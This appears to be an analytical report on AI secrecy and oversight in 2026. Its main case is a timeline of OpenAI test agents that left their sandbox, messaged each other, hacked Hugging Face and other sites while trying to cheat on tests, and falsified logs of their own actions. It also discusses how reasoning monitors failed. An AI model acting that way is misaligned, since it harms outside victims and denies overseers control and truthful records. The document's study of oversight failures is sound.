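The strongest reason to keep a powerful model from the public is that some abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day. Instead, selected partners had nine weeks to use it before Anthropic released anything comparable to the public, and the public version had its hacking skills largely blocked. Delaney and Acharya, who worry a great deal about hidden models, had proposed using the time before release this way, as an "adaptation buffer".

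Secrecy also makes copying harder. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) explains that the groups used distillation to make cheaper, less capable copies, and that they could strip out the safety features. Distillation requires a model's answers, so outsiders can't do it to a model they can't query. Companies that keep their best models to themselves therefore make covert development by states harder, but they also make their own work less visible.

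METR concedes that concealing a model's existence or abilities also offers some protection, because thieves are less likely to target something they haven't heard of. But that protection is fragile. Mythos stayed secret for only a few weeks before the leak, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try harder than a journalist to uncover a hidden model.

The most ordinary reason AI companies withhold information is to protect trade secrets. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the June release, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size or design of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or the data and methods used to build them. Competitors could use all of this information, but customers and citizens don't need most of it. Publishing it would also help less careful developers build similar models.

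### Withholding a model and withholding the facts

These arguments justify keeping a model's weights, its methods and some of its abilities from the general public. They are much weaker reasons to keep basic facts from overseers, who need to know that a model exists, what it can do, how the company uses it and what has gone wrong. A short confidential report on those points would help a thief very little, even if it leaked. METR compares this to how security researchers handle a newly discovered flaw, withholding the details at first but eventually disclosing them responsibly.

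A company can withhold a model from the public without withholding information about it. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but it published more than 200 pages about the model, including accounts of its own mistakes. It had also let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly showing GPT-6 Astra to federal officials in August, before its launch. Gizmodo asked OpenAI at the time how Astra was related to the unnamed model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and got no reply. Officials may have known the answer, but the public could not tell whether the two were the same model.

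A demonstration provides only limited oversight because the company chooses what to show and when. Outside testing is also limited if testers see a model only shortly before its announcement. By then, the company's staff may have been using it for weeks, as they had with Mythos Preview.

Outsiders had no clear right to know much of what these companies withheld, so most of it was not covert development. OpenAI could have published its loss record months earlier or not published it at all. Companies also decide how much of their internal use to report under their own safety policies. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026. The company published a report on the risks of its models that month, and the most capable model it covered was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires such reports to cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model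 could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic later said that in February it did not yet know how risky the early versions of Mythos were.

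## The Hugging Face break-in: what was known and when it was disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI has since published dates for much of what its staff saw and did beforehand, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of how an AI company responds to warnings. Staff first noticed a problem more than six weeks before the break-in.

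Most of the evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI, both published on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report. OpenAI set the limits of their investigation, which dealt almost entirely with the week of the attack, so the account of who knew what in May and June is OpenAI's own. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but the METR team's task did not include checking OpenAI's report.

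### From the first warning to the admission

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it meant for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission, and at about this time an OpenAI team notices | The warning does not reach the leaders who handle security incidents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
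| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline the same day |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | Agents are back on the internet within about a day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown AI system | The victim is the first to tell the public |
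| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role | The public learns who was responsible |

The warning came in late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which the agents were supposed to do. Oversight then failed at its second step, reporting. In its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it was weak at escalating early warnings and should have responded earlier to some of them.

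A second group at OpenAI, the on-call staff, learned of the problem on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a test of hacking skills and found that the agents were exchanging messages. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". They roughly understood what was going on, so the failure was at the third step, deciding to act. They may have thought that suspicious activity was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the rules were unclear in June.

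On 5 July, staff shut down the affected server, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Two groups had by then seen the agents' messages, but OpenAI writes that the messages' existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident. These leaders treated it as a software problem, repaired the software and let the tests resume two days later with agents that still behaved the same way. The immediate failure was in enforcement, since the measures didn't hold, but it followed from the earlier failure to report. If the leaders had known that agents had been doing this since May, they might have asked why the agents kept trying.

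OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the faulty software, about the flaw within a day, but it responded slowly to the agents that had exploited it. Part of the explanation is that software companies have well-established customs for reporting security flaws, but none existed for reporting that an AI agent had ignored its limits. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated such misbehaviour "largely as a research question", to be written up in its research publications.

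### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, partly with its own AI tools. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

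The next day, OpenAI still didn't know that it was the source of the attack, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. An alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure led to the discovery that OpenAI was the source. Hugging Face might well have found the connection without that alert, because its investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

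OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it made the connection. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Only one of the 56 days between the sighting in late May and the public admission passed after OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so publishing faster at that point would have made almost no difference.

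Stopping the responsible model took longer. Staff had reportedly shut down all work involving its model family by 23 July, but six days later they found another version and shut it down. To stop a dangerous model quickly, a company needs to know where every copy is running.

### What the investigators found

METR found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on their test, in which some of them had impossible tasks. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, while others refused.

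OpenAI could still shut the agents down, so the break-in was not loss of control in the strict sense. But it shows that agents can do serious damage without a long-term plan or any wish for power, and that a company can run hundreds of attacking agents for days without realising it.

A more important finding for future oversight is that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications were small, but investigators of AI misbehaviour depend heavily on logs kept by the developer, and these agents had already learned to tamper with theirs. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

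OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but it had not applied them to these tests. The company claims that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitors with the hindsight of this incident, so they are more likely to catch it than the monitors available in July. The method may also work less well on newer models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about misbehaviour.

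A new rule addresses the decision that staff got wrong in June. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule would have helped on 27 June only if the system had classed that alert as one of the most serious. It may not have, because a hacking test produces many signs of hacking.

### The other incidents

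OpenAI's admission left out another intrusion. On 28 July, an executive at Modal, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The intrusion had begun on 9 July and did not compromise Modal's own platform. The public had again learned of an incident from an affected company.

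The next case came to light in early September. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective discovered that agents had spent about two months posting on a German programming wiki. Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

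The wiki's moderators had noticed the posts by June and started deleting them, but they had no control over the agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found out and intervened. If so, OpenAI stopped the agents' activity without telling the public. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out.

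The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether the company told the regulator before or after the story broke. Nolan writes that no American law required the company to disclose such an incident. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 12 more websites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without permission.

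The Australian case was more serious because it involved non-public government files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an agent entered a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government made this public in late September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament in person (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Some of the delay may have been on the Australian side, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*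 (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. They had visited two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and accessed data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no access to non-public information and no sign of a break-in at the commission. Moon (2026) is titled *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, but "infiltrated" is a much stronger word than this evidence supports.

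Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported an incident closer to an attack, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The department found no damage. Transluce had found data about OpenAI's agents on the open web and alerted the company. It also found suspicious activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. That OpenAI needed outsiders to tell it where its agents had been suggests a problem with the first step, noticing.

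| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Modal customer | From 9 July | 28 July | 19 days | Modal, through Reuters |
| German wiki | About two months, including June | Early September | At least nine weeks | Reuters and independent researchers |
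| Australian Medicare site | June | Late September | About three months | The Australian government |
| US government sites | During training and testing | 25 September | Nine weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department |

Of these five incidents, OpenAI was the first to disclose only one, and only part of it. The Hugging Face break-in, which had the most obvious victim, became public fastest, probably because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and had good reason to tell its users. The wiki, by contrast, was nearly abandoned, so few people were around to complain.

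### Questions from Congress

After the Hugging Face attack but before the wiki story broke, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists what was missing from OpenAI's reply. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. It also did not say how often in the past year an internal model had exceeded its authorised limits, how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone, or whether it had shared information about the attack with any government agency.

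This was a plain failure of reporting, because people in government asked the right question and OpenAI withheld the answer. It is less clear that the two congressmen counted as people with power, since they could write letters and talk to the press but could not make OpenAI reply. Both are Democrats, and Ryan promised hearings if his party won the House of Representatives in November. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September that the agents' campaign had been "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed.

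Altman addressed the pace of the disclosures on 25 September, when he cited an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet. That reasonably explains why new cases kept appearing. Agents produce enormous numbers of records, and a company that publishes too early may report things its models did not do or alarm organisations that suffered no harm. But the review does not explain why the company stayed silent about cases that staff already knew of, such as the wiki.

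### Deadlines for disclosure

OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing this kind of misbehaviour, and promised one of its own. On 16 September it published its process, along with six incidents, and set targets of six and twelve business days. This was an improvement on deciding case by case, and outsiders can hold the company to a public target. But the process is voluntary, so OpenAI can miss or change a target without breaking any law.

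The effect of a disclosure deadline depends on when it starts to run. If it starts when a company concludes that an incident has occurred, OpenAI would have easily met even the shorter target, despite having missed the warnings for eight weeks. If it starts when an employee first sees an agent break its limits, OpenAI would have had to disclose something in early June. That rule would probably produce many reports of trivial misbehaviour, but one of them would have been about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

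Neither target is fast enough to protect the first victim of an attack like this one. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. A report due in six business days would have arrived after the attack was over. Disclosure this slow can warn other companies and help regulators spot patterns, but only people inside the developer could have stopped the attack.

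### Anthropic's three companies

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In July, it published an account of how its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests.

The main difference is that the public learned of these intrusions from Anthropic itself, but learned of most of OpenAI's from victims, reporters or researchers. That is to Anthropic's credit, but self-reporting can include only incidents that a company has found and chosen to publish, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic had no others. The disclosure also came after Anthropic had failed to contain its models, too late to prevent anything.

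Events in August showed that a developer may not be the first to know how its model has behaved. AAP reported further cases involving agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said it was working with AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, to get more details about its model's behaviour. OpenAI blamed one incident on a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside company that runs tests for it. An outside tester has to pass on a warning before the people who can change the model hear of it, but it also has less reason to keep quiet.

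### Did oversight work?

There is a respectable case that it did. The public knew about all of these incidents within about four months, whereas a decade passed between the first reports of the Soviet anthrax leak and proof of the programme behind it. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days. Employees spoke to reporters, which fits the argument that a secret known to many staff does not last. OpenAI stopped using the model responsible, paused some of its training and published a detailed account of its mistakes. Nobody died, and the damage was limited.

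The incidents also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will fail on a small scale before it fails on a large one, which gives people time to learn. OpenAI's new monitoring and rules for pausing show that it did learn something. A company that had hidden the incidents would have had much less reason to make those changes.

Preventing harm is much harder than finding out about it afterwards, and the record on prevention is poor. OpenAI's staff had warnings in late May, late June and early July, and the response failed at a different point each time. One part of the company had information that another lacked. These failures did not require anyone to deceive a rival or hide a data centre. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing signs and failing to act on them, and OpenAI's own dates support this.

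The later discoveries are also less reassuring than their number suggests. Researchers found the wiki posts because the agents, often using names that mentioned OpenAI, had written them on a public site that kept its edit history. Misbehaviour that stays inside a company's network leaves no such public trail. As with secret weapons programmes, outsiders cannot tell from the known cases what share of all incidents they catch.

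The staff who let the test continue on 27 June did not think lives were at stake and might have stopped it at once if they had, so their decision may not show how people would act in a real emergency. But the early signs of the Hugging Face attack looked minor even to specialists, and the agents progressed to a serious intrusion within a few days.

The second reading therefore matters more for catastrophe. A delay of weeks was tolerable because the agents were trying to get a better test score. It would not have been tolerable if they had been trying to copy themselves to computers that OpenAI does not control, because shutting down the originals would no longer have been enough. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is speculation, and OpenAI's other incidents kept providing warnings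 for months. But six weeks between the first sign of trouble and the harm was not enough in this case, and that interval will shrink as agents become more capable.

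## OpenAI's board and staff as checks, 2023 to 2026

The warnings about OpenAI's agents stalled inside the company weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The board can restrain OpenAI's leaders by dismissing the chief executive, and employees can do so by objecting, leaving or going to outsiders. Both groups have tried since 2023, with mixed results.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2023, a charity controlled OpenAI. The charity's six directors had a legal duty to make sure human-level AI benefits all of humanity, and no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

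On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) reports that they said Altman had not been open with them. They gave no examples. Greg Brockman, removed as chairman in the same vote, resigned that day.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group that their colleagues could join. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

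Some of the directors' reasons for removing Altman came out later. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in an interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from another senior executive.

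The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's removal. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The crisis is therefore imperfect evidence of how a board would respond to a dangerous model. But the directors complained that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, and a board in that position would struggle to judge whether a model was dangerous.

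### Why legal power was not enough

The directors had noticed what they considered a serious problem, heard about it from senior staff, and decided to act. They had the legal authority to do so but failed to enforce their decision.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but the company's value lay mostly in its researchers and its supply of computing power. Microsoft provided the computing power and was offering the researchers jobs. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders. Even a director who cared only about the charity's mission could reasonably have thought that worse than taking Altman back.

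Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company collapsed. No one can tell how many signed for that reason. Others may have thought the dismissal was unfair, or may not have wanted to be among the few who hadn't signed.

The board's vague explanation made matters worse. The directors gave employees no evidence, so the staff had little reason to side with them, whom most had probably never met, over a leader they knew. The board may have had a good reason to withhold details, because specific examples could have exposed the executives who supplied them.

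The board might have achieved more if it had lined up a successor whom the staff respected, spoken to Microsoft first, and agreed on what it could tell employees. But each of these steps would also have raised the chance that Altman found out early and organised his defence.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company shut the team down. *OpenAI exodus*, a blog post from that month, lists several other safety researchers who had left. One of them answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit.

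Such answers made more sense once the company's exit terms became public. Researchers received much of their pay as equity. When they left, they had to sign an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticise the company was content or had been silenced.

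Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He had resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise the company but still had to keep its secrets.

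The news site Vox published the story on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised, saying that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said they would keep their equity.

Altman's point that OpenAI had never used the clause was a weak defence, because people who believe a threat can stay quiet even if it is never carried out. Sayidali and colleagues write that press coverage made the company back down and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. This check worked only because one person, Kokotajlo, was willing to risk most of what his family owned.

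### What "Right to Warn" asked for

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to accept four principles. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former staff of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints the full text.

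Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not use equity to punish critics. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against someone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

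Companies had most reason to resist the last request, which was to let employees go public when other routes had failed. An employee could decide alone that they had failed, and publish details that helped a competitor or a thief. To limit this risk, the letter accepted that staff should go public only if no adequate internal process existed. The anonymous reporting channel is therefore the most important of the four requests, since a trusted channel would remove most of the excuse for leaks.

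Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Both points are fair, and they show how little outsiders could learn from such a warning. Readers knew that some insiders were worried, but not which model or decision worried them.

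### The October 2026 dismissals

By autumn 2026, some OpenAI employees talked to outside safety experts as part of their jobs. METR was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation, and Tomek Korbak was its technical contact at the company. Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

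OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depended on (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

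Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own version the day before in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They write that OpenAI was making up its rules for the unprecedented investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and coordinated with directors and top executives.

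Each of them reports hearing a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason that OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; the company told him verbally | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | His work needed that contact, and senior staff supported it |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

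Later in the month, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The same article notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. If the allegation is true, the company had good reason to worry about insiders, but the case has no evident connection to the three researchers.

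### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not published what information the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether they leaked secrets, broke a minor rule, or did their jobs in a way a manager disliked. The answer may differ for each of them, since Wang's case seems to involve an inbox and the other two seem to involve outside contacts.

The deleted messages don't settle whether the three were leaking designs. A leaker would want such messages to disappear, but so would a careful person who discusses sensitive work on a phone. Deletion also destroys any evidence in the messages that might have cleared them.

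The researchers deny being the source of an article in *The Information* on 1 September about an OpenAI model whose reasoning was harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour that they shared a memo meant for the board, and write that OpenAI never raised it with them. No court or independent investigator has published a finding on any of this. OpenAI may have ordinary legal reasons not to discuss personnel matters, and the researchers have an interest in how people see them.

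In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) see hypocrisy at OpenAI. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the access that employees have. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the employee who was its main contact with one of those evaluators. The inconsistency is less clear than they suggest, because a company can give evaluators wide access through official channels and still punish an employee who bypasses those channels. But employees need to be able to tell which channels are official. If the rules were changing from week to week, as the researchers' letter claims, even careful people could have broken them.

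The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what is allowed will avoid anything that might be forbidden, and may not tell an evaluator about a problem the evaluator ought to hear about. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations; they did not ask for their jobs back. Writing this down would take little effort and would help the company enforce its rules.

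Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the matter on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done quickly so that the models could be released on time.

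If that is accurate, the history of the break-in differs from OpenAI's own account, which describes warnings that did not reach the right leaders. These two employees did reach executives, who heard a specific and correct warning and put the schedule first. The executives' decision was the failure, and better reporting channels would not have fixed it.

### A profession without a licence

A licensed engineer who objects to a dangerous design has some support that AI researchers lack. American state licensing boards generally require engineers to put public safety first. If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers people, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Doctors in Britain have a similar duty to act when patients are at risk.

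| | Licensed engineer, US | Doctor, Britain | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether they may practise | State board | General Medical Council | Nobody; a company may hire anyone |
| Duty to the public | Binding; includes reporting danger when overruled | Binding; includes raising concerns about colleagues | Voluntary codes, such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery |
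| Heaviest professional penalty | Loss of licence | Removal from the medical register | Loss of membership |

In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery asks members to report risks and to consider blowing the whistle if their leaders don't act. But researchers don't have to join, and those it expels can keep working. The United States offered a licensing exam in software engineering for a few years, but the organisers dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

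A licence matters mainly because it makes a refusal harder to get around. Without one, if an AI researcher won't sign off on a rushed test, a manager can ask a colleague who will. That wouldn't work if everyone qualified to sign would risk their career by doing so. A licence also gives the researcher a reason for refusing that doesn't sound disloyal.

Professional duties have a mixed record, though. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. They had no power over the decision, and their managers overruled them. Seven astronauts died. Most American engineers in manufacturing don't even need a licence, because state laws exempt their employers.

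A professional body can provide an additional check, but it can act late, as a hospital scandal in Bristol shows. From around 1990, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin warned colleagues that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. The operations continued until 1995, and a public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more infants had died in the last few years of operations than would have been expected elsewhere. In 1998 the General Medical Council struck off one of the surgeons and the hospital's chief executive, a doctor who had failed to act on the warnings. By then Bolsin had moved to Australia, after finding it hard to get work in Britain.

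No comparable body could punish an AI executive who ignored a warning. Creating one would be difficult, because licensing works best where a profession agrees on what safe practice is. Structural engineers can check a beam against a published standard, but AI researchers have not agreed how much monitoring a test needs, and any standard they wrote might be out of date within a year. A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems. For example, a company could require a named person to approve each high-risk test, and that person could have a duty to report to an outside body if a manager overruled them.

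### Do AI workers keep quiet?

Movchan Agency surveyed AI workers and published the results on its own blog in October 2026 as *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the survey, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

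The 82% figure comes from a question that covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Somebody who didn't object to an exaggerated sales demonstration would count, as would somebody who said nothing about a dangerous model, so the share who kept quiet about safety could be much lower.

The survey's sample size matters less than who responded. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points around 82%, which would barely affect the conclusion. But if people with complaints were more likely to respond, the figure would be too high even with thousands of respondents. "AI workers" is also a broad category, and people who add a chatbot to a shopping site may have little in common with those who train frontier models. The survey is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

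The reasons are more informative than the percentage because they match what happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo came close to losing his equity, and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 fear that their treatment has frightened their former colleagues. Sayidali and colleagues describe another case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Employees who can't tell whether a dismissal was justified may assume it was retaliation.

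### When staff act together

A large group that objects is much harder to punish than an individual, who can lose a career. OpenAI's employees showed this in November 2023, when they overruled the board within days. They used their power against the only body that could dismiss the chief executive.

Solidarity also put pressure on anyone who disagreed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and an ally of Sutskever, refused to sign the letter against the board. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner links his dismissal partly to his refusal to sign and to a memo he wrote criticising the company's security. thezvi warns in *OpenAI #8* that this is only one side of the story, and OpenAI had not responded to it at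 the time. Like the 2026 case, this one involved an alleged leak, a denial and no public evidence.

The same kind of pressure can support oversight. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on software that analysed military drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after an idea of Wang's about the speed of AI development.

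That is a lot of people, but OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, so they were a much smaller share of staff than the 90% or more who signed the 2023 letter. That letter also had three advantages that a safety petition lacks: it made one simple demand, its signatories had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and success would protect their equity. Employees who want to delay a product are asking their colleagues to accept a financial loss, often over a danger they disagree about.

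OpenAI's staff could still threaten to leave. Losing a few dozen people who understand how to train the best models might delay a project, and rivals would be glad to hire them. But leaving may do little for safety if they carry on the same work for a rival. The threat will also weaken, probably within a few years, as AI systems take over more of the research, because a company can ignore a walkout by people it no longer needs.

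### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has tried to solve the problem of control through its legal structure. Its filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, gives ordinary shareholders almost no say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) explains how the structure divides power between two groups.

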